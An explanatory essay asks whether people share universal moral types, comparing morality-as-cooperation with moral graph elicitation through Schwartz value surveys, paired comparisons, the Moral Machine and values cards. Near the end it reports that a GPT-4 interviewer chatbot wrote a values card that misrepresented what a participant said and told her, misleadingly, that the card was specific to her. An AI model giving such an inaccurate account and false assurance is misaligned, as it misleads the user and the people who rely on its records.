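# Moral graph elicitation and morality-as-cooperation: are there universal moral types that people share?

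## What it would mean for people to share moral types

A moral type is a broad class of moral value, such as loyalty to one's group. A rule against informing on a neighbour and a rule about helping with the village harvest both belong to this type. Moral rules differ from one society to the next, and anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether they are local versions of a few moral types that people everywhere recognise.

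Two recent research programmes bear on the question. Morality-as-cooperation holds that morals are biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. It identifies seven moral types (family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property) and predicts that all cultures value them. Moral graph elicitation is a method of interviewing people about what guides their choices and asking them which values are wiser; its inventors want to use the answers to steer AI models. How far either programme bears on universality depends on what it means to "share" a moral type, and the older dispute shows why that needs careful definition.

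### From Hume and Locke to Brown and Prinz

In Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751), a traveller describes a country whose most admired citizen married his sister, put his own infant to death and helped to stab a friend who had once saved his life. The country is ancient Athens, though the stabbing is based on Brutus's part in the killing of Caesar. The narrator, usually taken to speak for Hume, replies by describing France as an Athenian would see it, as a country where men seduce their friends' wives and fight duels over a joke. He compares the two peoples to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain and are pulled by the same gravity, but flow in opposite directions because the ground slopes differently. He says that Athenians and Frenchmen both esteem humanity, fidelity, justice and courage. An Athenian father who left his baby to die would say that he did it out of love, because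 he thought the poverty it would inherit was worse than death.

John Locke had used the same custom to make the opposite point. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), he argued that because Greeks and Romans exposed their infants without remorse, even the duty of parents to cherish their children cannot be innate. Earlier in the same chapter, he had said that almost every moral principle is slighted and condemned by some whole society.

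Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, quote that sentence of Locke's, contrast it with Hume's view, and conclude from a survey of 60 societies that Hume was right and Locke wrong. But their quotation omits a parenthesis in which Locke exempted the rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together", adding that societies commonly neglect even these in dealing with one another. The exemption covers much of what morality-as-cooperation counts as morality. Locke also remarked that thieves keep faith among themselves because their gangs would otherwise fall apart, and he thought people praise virtue so widely because they benefit when others are virtuous. He was arguing that moral rules are not innate, and he said outright that disagreement over them does not bring their truth into question. Evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation therefore counts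 much less against Locke's full sentence than against the shortened version that Curry and colleagues quote.

Hume also allowed an exception. The narrator of Hume's dialogue is asked about the philosopher Diogenes, who satisfied his appetites in public, and the devout Pascal, who refused himself innocent pleasures in private. He concedes that nobody can predict what people will admire when they are full of religious or philosophical enthusiasm. This is a large exception, because so much of the world's morality is religious.

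The modern counterpart to Hume is the anthropologist Donald Brown, who published *Human Universals* in 1991. In a retrospective essay, *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalls that he started out as a typical relativist and changed his mind partly because he lost a bet with a colleague about sex differences. By then fieldworkers had overturned several famous reports of exotic exceptions, including the claim that the Hopi had no sense of time. Brown presented his universals as an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People". His list has an entry for moral sentiments and, directly after it, one for their limited effective range. Curry and colleagues pick out reciprocity, generosity, empathy, etiquette, hospitality, sexual modesty and property from the moral notions he counted as universal. They add that the book gives no data for these, and treat them as hypotheses that still need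 evidence.

By contrast, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in his 2007 book that moral judgements express emotions, that these emotions vary between cultures, and that the anthropological record shows this variation. He concluded that if there are substantive universal moral rules, nobody has yet identified them. In *Is Morality Innate?*, he argues that even a ban on harm, which looks like the best candidate, reduces to "harm only when the pros outweigh the cons", because societies permit harm in war, punishment, initiation and sport, with no principled limit on the exceptions. That rule would be just as true with any other verb in place of "harm".

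He grants that sharing is nearly universal, but the amounts differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%.

Prinz's concessions bring him much closer to Hume. He allows that broad moral categories, as opposed to rules, "may be universal", though he doubts that they are innate or moral in themselves. In his Philosophy Now article *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, he observes that no group would last long if it encouraged gratuitous attacks on neighbours or discouraged child-rearing, and that within such limits almost anything is possible. Rosas (2012) quotes his view that our evolved social emotions are "too vague to translate into action" until a culture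 gives them content. Hume's narrator likewise says that people reason from the same principles to very different conclusions. The two can agree about most of the facts, but they differ over whether the common part is specific enough, and moral enough, to count as a shared morality.

### Five claims that go by one name

"People share moral types" can mean at least five things, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

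1. *Shared approval*: every society that passes moral judgement on a type of conduct judges it good.
2. *Shared presence*: every society has the type among its moral values.
3. *Shared structure*: people everywhere separate moral values into the same types.
4. *Shared ranking*: people everywhere give the same types priority when types conflict.
5. *Shared application*: people everywhere draw the same conduct from a type in a given case.

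Property shows how different the two ends of the list are. Even if every society condemns theft, societies can disagree about what counts as theft. Curry and colleagues noticed in their ethnographic sources that societies varied a good deal in who could own things (men, women, children, chiefs) and in what they could own (land, movable goods, other people). Suppose a household's goats belong to the husband in one village and to the wife in another. If a wife sells a goat without asking, her neighbours in the first village call her a thief, while those in the second think she sold her own animal. The villages share approval of respect for property but not its application, since they judge the same act in opposite ways. The consequences are worse where people can own other people, because respect for property then counts against helping a slave escape.

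The approval claim is also limited by the codebook for the 60-society study, which counts a norm against stealing if it forbids stealing "from your group at least". A society of raiders who never rob each other would therefore count as evidence of shared approval, which is the pattern Locke described in his parenthesis.

Brown borrowed from linguistics a distinction between absolute universals, near-universals and conditional universals, which have the form "if a society has this, it also has that". Shared approval is a conditional universal because it claims only that if a society moralises the conduct at all, it approves of it. One society that judged the conduct bad would refute the claim, but any number of societies with no recorded opinion would not. Shared presence is an absolute universal and is harder to establish, since a gap in the record may mean that the value was missing or only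 that no ethnographer wrote it down. Curry and colleagues report shared approval and shared presence separately, pointing out that a value could be positive wherever it appears and still be rare.

Shared structure depends on how people sort what they praise. In a village where everyone is related, people might praise helping a cousin and being loyal to the village without treating these as different virtues. An ethnographer would record approval of both family and group, but the record wouldn't show whether the villagers separate them. Cultures may also differ in what they count as a moral matter at all. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), a review of cross-cultural research, describes studies in which Indians and Brazilians treated as moral many matters that Americans considered convention or personal choice.

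Shared ranking is the claim with the fewest defenders. In the ethnographies that Curry and colleagues read, family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others. Revenge seemed to be an overwhelming duty in one place but to matter less than group solidarity in another. These were impressions, because their method recorded only whether a value was present. Rankings can also differ within a single tradition. In a comment on their study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

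Disagreement of this kind is consistent with morality-as-cooperation. Curry and colleagues predict that societies facing different problems of cooperation will put different values first. Hume similarly expected people to celebrate the military virtues above the peaceful ones in times of war and disorder. Evidence that rankings vary independently of circumstances would count against the prediction.

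The list orders the claims by how much agreement each requires, but a claim can hold even when a less demanding one does not. Two peoples might agree exactly on what counts as stealing but disagree about whether a starving man may do it. They would then share an application of property but not its rank.

### Types, rules and judgements

The Athenian infant shows a second source of confusion. Hume and Locke agree about what Athenian fathers did, but Locke considers the rule "parents, preserve your children" and finds that whole nations ignored it, while Hume considers the concern for one's child that he thinks lay behind the father's choice, and finds that familiar. A moral type such as family is broader than a rule, and a rule is broader than a judgement on a case, such as the judgement that this father was wrong to leave this child on the hillside. People who agree at one of these levels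 may still disagree at the next one down.

Prinz describes how a theory could allow for this variation. A universal schema might read "don't harm *x*, unless *P*", with each culture filling in who *x* is (kin, neighbours, cows, everybody) and what *P* allows. The more each culture has to fill in, the less we learn about what people will do from finding the schema everywhere.

What people value is also distinct from what is valuable. Surveys, interviews and ethnographies can show that people everywhere think well of bravery, but that alone doesn't show that bravery is good, since everyone might be mistaken. Hume famously warned about this move from "is" to "ought". Locke and Hume, on opposite sides of the old dispute, both kept the two apart. Locke believed that moral rules were demonstrably true even where whole nations rejected them, and Hume's narrator argues only that people start from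 the same place in morals, not that they reason correctly about them. Writers blur the distinction when they use "value" both for what someone cares about and for what is worth caring about. The five claims about sharing all concern what people care about.

### Where the two programmes came from

Oliver Scott Curry developed morality-as-cooperation in work published from 2005 onwards and pursued it at Oxford's Institute of Cognitive and Evolutionary Anthropology. He and his co-authors say that anthropology has never had an adequate account of morality, and they offer theirs as a unified theory. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* states the group's working hypothesis that rules promoting cooperation form the basis of all human morality.

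Earlier writers had also tied morality to cooperation, but Curry added the step of taking the list of types from the theory of non-zero-sum games. In these games, all players can gain, or limit their losses, by how they coordinate, whereas in a zero-sum game one player can gain only at another's expense. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both do well if each keeps left. Two stags competing for a mate cannot both win, but both avoid being gored if they settle the matter by roaring. Non-zero-sum games come in several varieties with different solutions, and Curry argues that each solution corresponds to a type of moral value.

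The main rival to morality-as-cooperation is moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first proposed in 2004 after comparing existing catalogues of moral concerns to see what recurred. The best-known version sorts morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a later revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Curry and colleagues object that the theory has no separate place for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, and that care and purity do not correspond to any particular kind of cooperation. So the two best-known lists of moral types disagree about what the types are. This disagreement matters most for shared structure, because a researcher could find that people everywhere approve of everything on both lists and still not know which list, if either, matches the way people divide up morality.

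Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed moral graph elicitation to solve an engineering problem. OpenAI funded the work, and Ryan Lowe contributed to it, mostly while he was a researcher at OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) worry that an AI model which does whatever its operator asks can still do harm. For example, a model that helps a party to win votes may, under competition, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. They therefore wanted to build an alignment target out of human values. An alignment target is a data structure that developers can turn into the objective an AI model is trained towards. In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how a model should respond to a particular request, such as a parent's question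 about disobedient children. It writes up each value as a short "values card", and participants then say which of two cards is wiser in that context.

The two programmes arose separately and collect different things. Morality-as-cooperation describes types, which Klingefjord and colleagues set out to avoid because, they write, a single word like "justice" or "family" has too little substance to shape what a model does. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing, and they reject as too vague the philosopher Iason Gabriel's earlier definition of values as facts about what is good or bad. If a woman's brother keeps asking her for money, a morality-as-cooperation researcher would want to know whether she thinks it good to help family, and how her answer compares with answers from other societies. An interviewer for a moral graph would want to know what she pays attention to when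 she decides whether to lend, perhaps whether the loan would make him more able to support himself.

Their evidence therefore addresses different claims on the list of five. Curry and his colleagues have tested shared approval most directly, and they have some evidence on presence and structure. In moral graph elicitation, participants judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation, which comes closer to testing ranking and application. But all participants in the published trial were American, so their agreement could not by itself show that people elsewhere would choose the same values.

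## Asking people to rate, rank and trade off moral values

The ethnographies behind the 60-society study gave only impressions of which values people put first, so researchers who want to test whether populations rank values the same way mostly ask people directly. To learn whether people in two countries consider honesty more important than loyalty, for example, a researcher can ask them to score each value, rank a list of values, choose between two values at a time, choose between outcomes that can't satisfy both values, or vote on statements that other people have written. These methods yield different kinds of order, and two populations can agree on one kind and disagree on another.

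### Ratings and rankings

On a rating scale, people give each value a score, so they can rate two values equally or show how much more one matters to them than another. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey, people rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Most of the scale is positive because people find most values desirable. The morality-as-cooperation questionnaire also uses ratings.

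Raw ratings mislead when some people rate everything high. Suppose Ana gives honesty 6, loyalty 7 and obedience 5, while Ben gives them 5, 3 and 1. Ana's raw score for honesty is higher, but honesty is Ben's highest value and only Ana's second. To centre the ratings, a researcher subtracts each person's mean, which is 6 for Ana and 3 for Ben. Ana's scores become 0, +1 and −1, and Ben's become +2, 0 and −2, so Ben now appears to give honesty more weight relative to other values than Ana does. Centring also helps with correlations. In a sample that mixes people like Ana with people like Ben, those who rate honesty high also tend to rate obedience high, and the two values seem related merely because some people give higher ratings overall.

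The drawback is that Ana may really care more about all three values, and her centred scores would not show it. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so nobody can score above average on everything.

A full ranking has the same limitation from the start. In psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, people put each of two lists of 18 values in order. They have to separate values that they might otherwise all call supremely important, but the ranking doesn't show how much more important one value is to them than the next. Someone who cherishes every value and someone who cares little for any of them could hand in the same ranking. Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists overlap a good deal. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, built reliable measures of eight of Schwartz's ten types of value from Rokeach's items.

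### Schwartz's circle and the order of values across nations

Schwartz sorted values by the motive they express and arranged the ten types in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring types are compatible, and types on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who lives by custom and obedience will find it hard to pursue novelty as well. The two oppositions across the circle are between openness to change and conservation, and between concern for others and concern for one's own success and status.

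To test the circle, researchers map the values, placing two values closer together the more strongly people's ratings of them correlate. If Schwartz is right, the types should form separate regions in the predicted order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report that separate maps for 47 cultures supported the ten types. This is evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't favour the seven types of morality-as-cooperation. Schwartz's types cover values in general, including pleasure and wealth, and they divide the moral ones differently. Returning favours falls under security, along with cleanliness and national security. Honouring parents falls under conformity, and loyalty falls under benevolence, along with honesty and forgiveness.

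Schwartz and Bardi mainly asked whether nations put the types in the same order. They used samples from 13 nations that were representative or nearly so, and then looked for the same pattern among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted so that each sample has a mean of about 4.

| Type | What it covers | 13 nations | Teachers | Students |
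|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | welfare of people one knows | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | restraint, obedience, politeness | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
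| Hedonism | pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | status and control over others | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

They then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages of all the other nations in the set. The mean correlation was .92 for the 13 nations, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. Some nations giving higher ratings overall cannot explain this, because adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change a correlation.

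Africa is the main exception. Student samples from six African nations had a mean correlation of only .73 with the world average, and Ugandan students had the lowest, at .57. Teachers and students in every black African sample rated conformity above all other types and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Some of the gap may come from unreliable answers, because in six samples, most of them African, several types did not separate on the map. But the African samples agreed closely with one another (.92 for teachers and .94 for students), which looks more like a different ranking than noise. This difference could not have shown up in the 13 national samples, because the only African one consisted of white South Africans, who had the highest correlation of all.

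A correlation of .9 also leaves room for disagreement about which value types matter most. Singapore's correlation was .89, even though its teachers put security first and self-direction fifth, while teachers worldwide put them fourth and second. Much of the agreement is about which types come last. Power, tradition and stimulation account for more than three-fifths of the variance among the ten averages for the 13 nations, so a nation that puts those three last will correlate well with the others even if it reorders several of the types above them.

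These are also averages across many people who disagree. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that a person's country explains only 2–12% of the variation in how people rate values. Most disagreement about values is therefore between people in the same country, which is evidence against both the idea that each nation has its own morality and the idea that everyone ranks values the same way.

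Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because no group can survive without cooperative relations among its members, an explanation similar to Curry's. They consider it plausible but did not test it. In their overview of earlier research, Curry and colleagues note that Schwartz's first study, in 20 countries, found tradition, conformity and benevolence more important in communal societies, and self-direction, stimulation and universalism more important in contractual ones. This fits Curry and colleagues' prediction that priorities depend on social circumstances.

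*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) found an order that differs from the common one at the top. The stability of society came first and caring for people close to oneself second. The study used a later version of Schwartz's theory with narrower types. In an earlier Chinese study, following rules came first and the stability of society fourth. The 2025 study attributes its result to patriotism and the state's measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. If that is right, the top of a nation's ranking can change within a few years, although differences between the two samples could also explain the change.

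### Choosing between two values at a time

Ranking a long list is hard work, since a list of 18 values has to settle 153 pairs. In paired comparison, people see two values at a time and say which matters more. No one has to judge every pair, because researchers can combine many people's choices into one scale. The standard tool is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each value a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing value A over value B is A's share of their combined strength:

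P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose honesty has strength 4, loyalty 2 and obedience 1. People will then choose honesty over loyalty 4/(4 + 2) = 67% of the time, loyalty over obedience 2/(2 + 1) = 67% of the time, and honesty over obedience 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. In practice, researchers start with the percentages and find the strengths that fit them best. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. Unlike a ranking, the strengths show how far apart the values are. But they have no zero point, so a value could rank first merely because people disliked it least.

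The model also assumes that one scale fits the whole population. Suppose a population has three groups of equal size. The first ranks honesty above loyalty above obedience, the second ranks loyalty above obedience above honesty, and the third ranks obedience above honesty above loyalty. Again 67% choose honesty over loyalty and 67% choose loyalty over obedience. But only 33% choose honesty over obedience, where the strengths in the first example predicted 80%. Fitting the model to all three results gives the three values equal strengths, which looks like indifference even though everyone has firm priorities. Researchers who infer a shared ranking from fitted strengths therefore need to check how well the model predicts the results for each pair.

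### Forced trade-offs: the Moral Machine

People may say that they value both honesty and loyalty without having had to give one up for the other. In a forced trade-off, they choose between two outcomes that each involve a sacrifice, and the researcher infers their priorities from their choices. The largest example is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

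Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

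Because the contrasts varied separately, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old, as would happen if visitors saved the young about three times in four. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered a survey about themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people all favored the same side of every contrast. In nearly all countries, visitors preferred to spare women over men.

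The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their choices and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan;
- a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. But Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference before grouping the countries, to show how far each country stood from the international average. This magnifies differences of degree, so a country can score low on sparing the young and still spare them more often than not. Countries in the same cluster can also differ widely. According to Quartz's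 *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, Japan ranked first for sparing pedestrians over passengers and China ranked 116th.

Some of the differences correlated with social conditions. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and visitors from more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. These patterns suggest that people's priorities partly reflect the institutions they live under, as Curry's theory would also predict. But we can learn little about the seven moral types themselves from the experiment, because Awad and colleagues did not vary whether a character was the visitor's relative or spouse, so nobody had to weigh family against a greater number of lives.

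The main objection to the method, which Awad and colleagues accept, is that the participants selected themselves. The visitors probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars more than they resemble other people in their own countries. A country needed only 100 respondents to enter the cluster analysis, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* points out that large parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East took no part. Awad and colleagues reply that the results correlate with independent measures. The more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its visitors' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of .49). This makes it unlikely that the national differences are noise, but people who never go online might still choose differently from the visitors, and a sample of people with similar habits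 may make countries look more alike than they are.

The format also gave visitors no way to answer that the car should ignore age altogether, as a German ethics commission recommended in 2017. Those who held that view had to follow some other rule, such as always staying on course, and their answers then counted as a weak preference about age rather than a rejection of the question. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objected in Quartz that cars would rarely face such stark choices. That is a good reason not to write the results into traffic law, but an artificial case can still show which of two things a person puts first.

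### Voting on written statements

In all the methods so far, the researcher decides what people compare. On Pol.is, an online platform for public consultation, participants can submit their own short statements and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The software then groups participants who voted alike and searches for statements that win support in every group, a principle known as bridging.

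Bridging can reverse the result of a simple count. Suppose 800 participants belong to one cluster and 200 to another. If 90% of the large cluster and 10% of the small one support a statement, it gets 740 votes. If 70% of each cluster support a second statement, it gets 700. One way to score bridging is to multiply the clusters' levels of support, which gives the first statement 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The resulting order shows how widely people accept each statement, but it is weak evidence of which statements they would prioritize, since someone can agree with two conflicting statements without ever having to choose between them.

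Bridging also favours vague wording, because people who disagree can each interpret a vague statement as supporting their own view. One statement from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used Pol.is to draw up principles for an AI model, was that the AI should always do the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that voting for the same comment means two people hold the same value.

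### Whether the words mean the same to everyone

That doubt applies to ratings, rankings and paired comparisons as well. If "honesty" means refusing to cheat in one country and speaking bluntly in another, two nations can both put it first without sharing a priority. Schwartz and Bardi left out 11 of the words in the survey, including "self-respect" and "true friendship", because their meaning varied between cultures. They judged meaning by a word's place on the map. If people's ratings of honesty correlate with their ratings of helpfulness and loyalty in every country, the word probably expresses a similar motive in all of them. Honesty passed this test, though people who share a motive can still act on it differently.

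The European Social Survey replaced single words with short descriptions of a person and what is important to them. These descriptions can still change meaning in translation. In *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) revised the descriptions and tested in several languages whether people interpreted them consistently.

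Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered. For honesty, 21 of 36 British participants mentioned relationships, while no single example came up in half of the Brazilian or Indian answers. Answers varied so much within each country that clear national differences were rare. In a second study, 677 Brazilian and British students saw examples of conduct and picked from a list of six the value each one promoted. The Brazilians reliably matched 94 of 138 examples to the intended value, and the British 110 of 137. Both groups did so for every example of honesty.

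People can therefore usually recognise a foreign example of a value even if it wouldn't have occurred to them. There were exceptions, such as "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84% of Brazilians took as an example of self-discipline and 83% of Britons as an example of freedom. Hanel and colleagues also cite a finding that Turks value equality as highly as other Europeans do but support gender equality less, so the two groups agree on the value but disagree about what it requires. Matching an example to a value is easier than deciding a hard case. Nobody in either study had to say whether a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis at the family's request is being dishonest, and two people who both rank honesty first might well give different answers.

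## Values as criteria people use in choosing: the values card

Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they attend to when making a choice, rather than which value words they endorse, because words like "honesty" are ambiguous. They take their definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Edelman had already developed most of their format and first used it in interviews conducted by hand.

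### From Taylor's definition to the card

Taylor used the term "strong evaluation" for judging the worth of a desire, not just its strength. Someone choosing between two cakes only has to work out which she wants more. Someone who would enjoy humiliating a rival but thinks it would be petty is judging the desire itself, and needs words like "noble" and "base" or "courageous" and "cowardly" to do it.

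The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already argued that people are distinctive in being able to want some desires and want to be rid of others. According to the essay *Charles Taylor*, Taylor welcomed this but thought it left out people's judgments about the worth of their desires. A smoker might want to lose the desire for cigarettes only because they cost too much, without thinking less of himself for having it. Taylor held that all human agents are strong evaluators, meaning that they make such judgments of worth. *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends him against counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston. If some people only ever weigh one desire against another, they have no values in Taylor's sense for an interviewer to find.

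Klingefjord and colleagues follow Taylor in defining values as criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend, you want it to be open and to allow the intimacy you value in a friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because wanting the restaurant to be open doesn't reflect what you cherish.

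To make the definition usable in an interview, moral graph elicitation builds on the idea of an attentional policy, a criterion that a person attends to when making a choice. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, explains it with a joke made among colleagues. Before he chooses to make the joke, he has already made the bigger choice to direct his attention to finding witty things to say. Nobody can listen for wit, tact, precision and kindness all at once, so the policies a person actually uses reveal something about her priorities, as a forced trade-off does.

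Some attentional policies are constitutive, meaning that the person considers following them part of living well. Edelman contrasts three cases. He watches the road because he doesn't want to crash. He speaks carefully at work because his boss fires people who don't. He is open with friends because he has come to think openness is part of a good friendship. All three policies have benefits, but only the benefits of openness are evidence for something larger. The distinction depends on the person's reasons, so speaking carefully could be constitutive for a scientist who thinks precision is part of doing science well.

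Edelman suggests several ways to tell the two kinds apart:

- Ask why the policy is wise. Instrumental policies tend to have a few reasons that point to one outcome, while constitutive ones have many loosely connected reasons.
- Ask the person to imagine getting the benefit anyway. A driver who could not crash would happily stop watching the road.
- Ask whether she would hand the task to a clone. People would delegate watching the road but not being open with their friends.
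- Ask whether she keeps checking that the policy is working, as people do with means to an end.

He reports that the answers almost always agree, but gives no data.

In the final definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies, along with a title and a one-sentence summary. The policies are the important part, and Klingefjord and colleagues advise readers to ignore the title and summary, which a language model generates.

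### Preferences, rules and slogans

To show what the definition changes, Klingefjord and colleagues imagine a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks a chatbot what to do. They compare four kinds of guidance that developers could collect from people on the left and the right. The criteria in the bottom row come from participants in their trial.

| Kind of guidance | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
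| Preference | Leftist abortion policies | Rightist abortion policies |
| Rule | "Pro-choice" | "Follow the word of the religious leader" |
| Value, broadly defined | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Value as a choice criterion | Can I encourage her to choose for herself, without an agenda of my own? Can I help her find actions that affirm her autonomy? | Can I help her find people with more wisdom and life experience? Can I help her see her life through older eyes? |

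They also distinguish values from goals, which people often adopt to pursue a value, and from ideological statements, which aim to justify one social or political order over another. Many slogans are ideological statements.

The preferences and rules conflict, but a chatbot could meet all four criteria in the bottom row in a single reply. However, the preferences are about abortion itself, while the criteria are about how to advise someone considering an abortion. Two people could accept all four criteria and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong.

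### Three values called honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the format with three cards that people might all call "honesty":

- *Epistemic Humility* directs attention to the strength of one's evidence: doubts about one's methods, the line between fact and speculation, and whether counter-evidence should change one's view.
- *Honest Exchange* directs attention to the listener: how they could misread one's words, which details would give a full picture, and when to invite them to share what they know.
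- *Embodied Authenticity* directs attention inward: whether the words feel true in one's body, and whether one is speaking from the heart even when it is risky.

Three doctors treating a dying patient could all approve of honesty but each hold a different value. The doctor guided by the first card would avoid sounding more certain of the prognosis than the tests justify. The one guided by the second would check what the patient had understood, and the one guided by the third would notice her own unease at repeating the family's reassurances.

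How many people share a value on this definition depends on how strictly one compares cards. Klingefjord and colleagues merge two cards only if someone following one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and if each author would feel that the other's card fully captured what they cared about. A looser test might merge the three honesty cards into one, while hardly anybody would share a value under a stricter test. A language model decides whether two cards match. When it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card, written after somebody else's interview, and says how well it fits. Afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well, either because they shared the value or because people readily accept a card that is roughly right.

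### The interview

People asked about their values usually answer with goals, rules or slogans, so the interviewer has to lead them to attentional policies. In the trial the interviewer was a chatbot running on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. It had four strategies:

- It usually began by asking what the participant attends to when choosing by the value in question.
- If the participant offered a rule or slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
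- If that failed, it could ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value.
- If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone the participant admires, and what that person would attend to.

The chatbot's next instruction was to check that the policies were constitutive. A separate prompt turned them into a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

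They publish one of these conversations in full. Their language model rated the participant's first answer to the question about the Christian girl the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian then, but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

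The chatbot asked what she noticed when she looked back. She said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She now thinks about how others would feel, but at the time she was frightened and did not fully consider the outcome of her actions. When the chatbot asked whether attending to these things helped her find the right path, she said it would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes.

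Under the resulting card, *Religious Adherence*, ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, situations where the beliefs guide decisions, and the consequences of not adhering to them. She replied "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because she said she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her rather than a guide for its conversations with everyone, but she refused again. It then asked about its conversations with her alone, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

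The card is less divisive than her first message, but it is a poor record of what she said. It omits the most specific things she reported attending to, which were the feelings of others and the full outcome of an action. It also omits her condition, stated three times, that the user be a Christian. It adds loyalty and blessing, words she never used. In the one past decision she described, she said she would not have followed her faith. The chatbot didn't ask anything like Edelman's questions about losing the benefit or handing the task to a clone. Its assurance was also misleading, because the cards were collected to build a shared alignment target.

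### Whether the format filters out political convictions

The definition of values in Edelman's 2021 draft excludes political causes, visions of what a family or a nation should be like, and standards to which people push others to conform. He accepts that these are "values" in one ordinary sense, but not in the sense that interests him. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Full-Stack Alignment* that moral graph elicitation filters out preferences that come from ideological affiliation.

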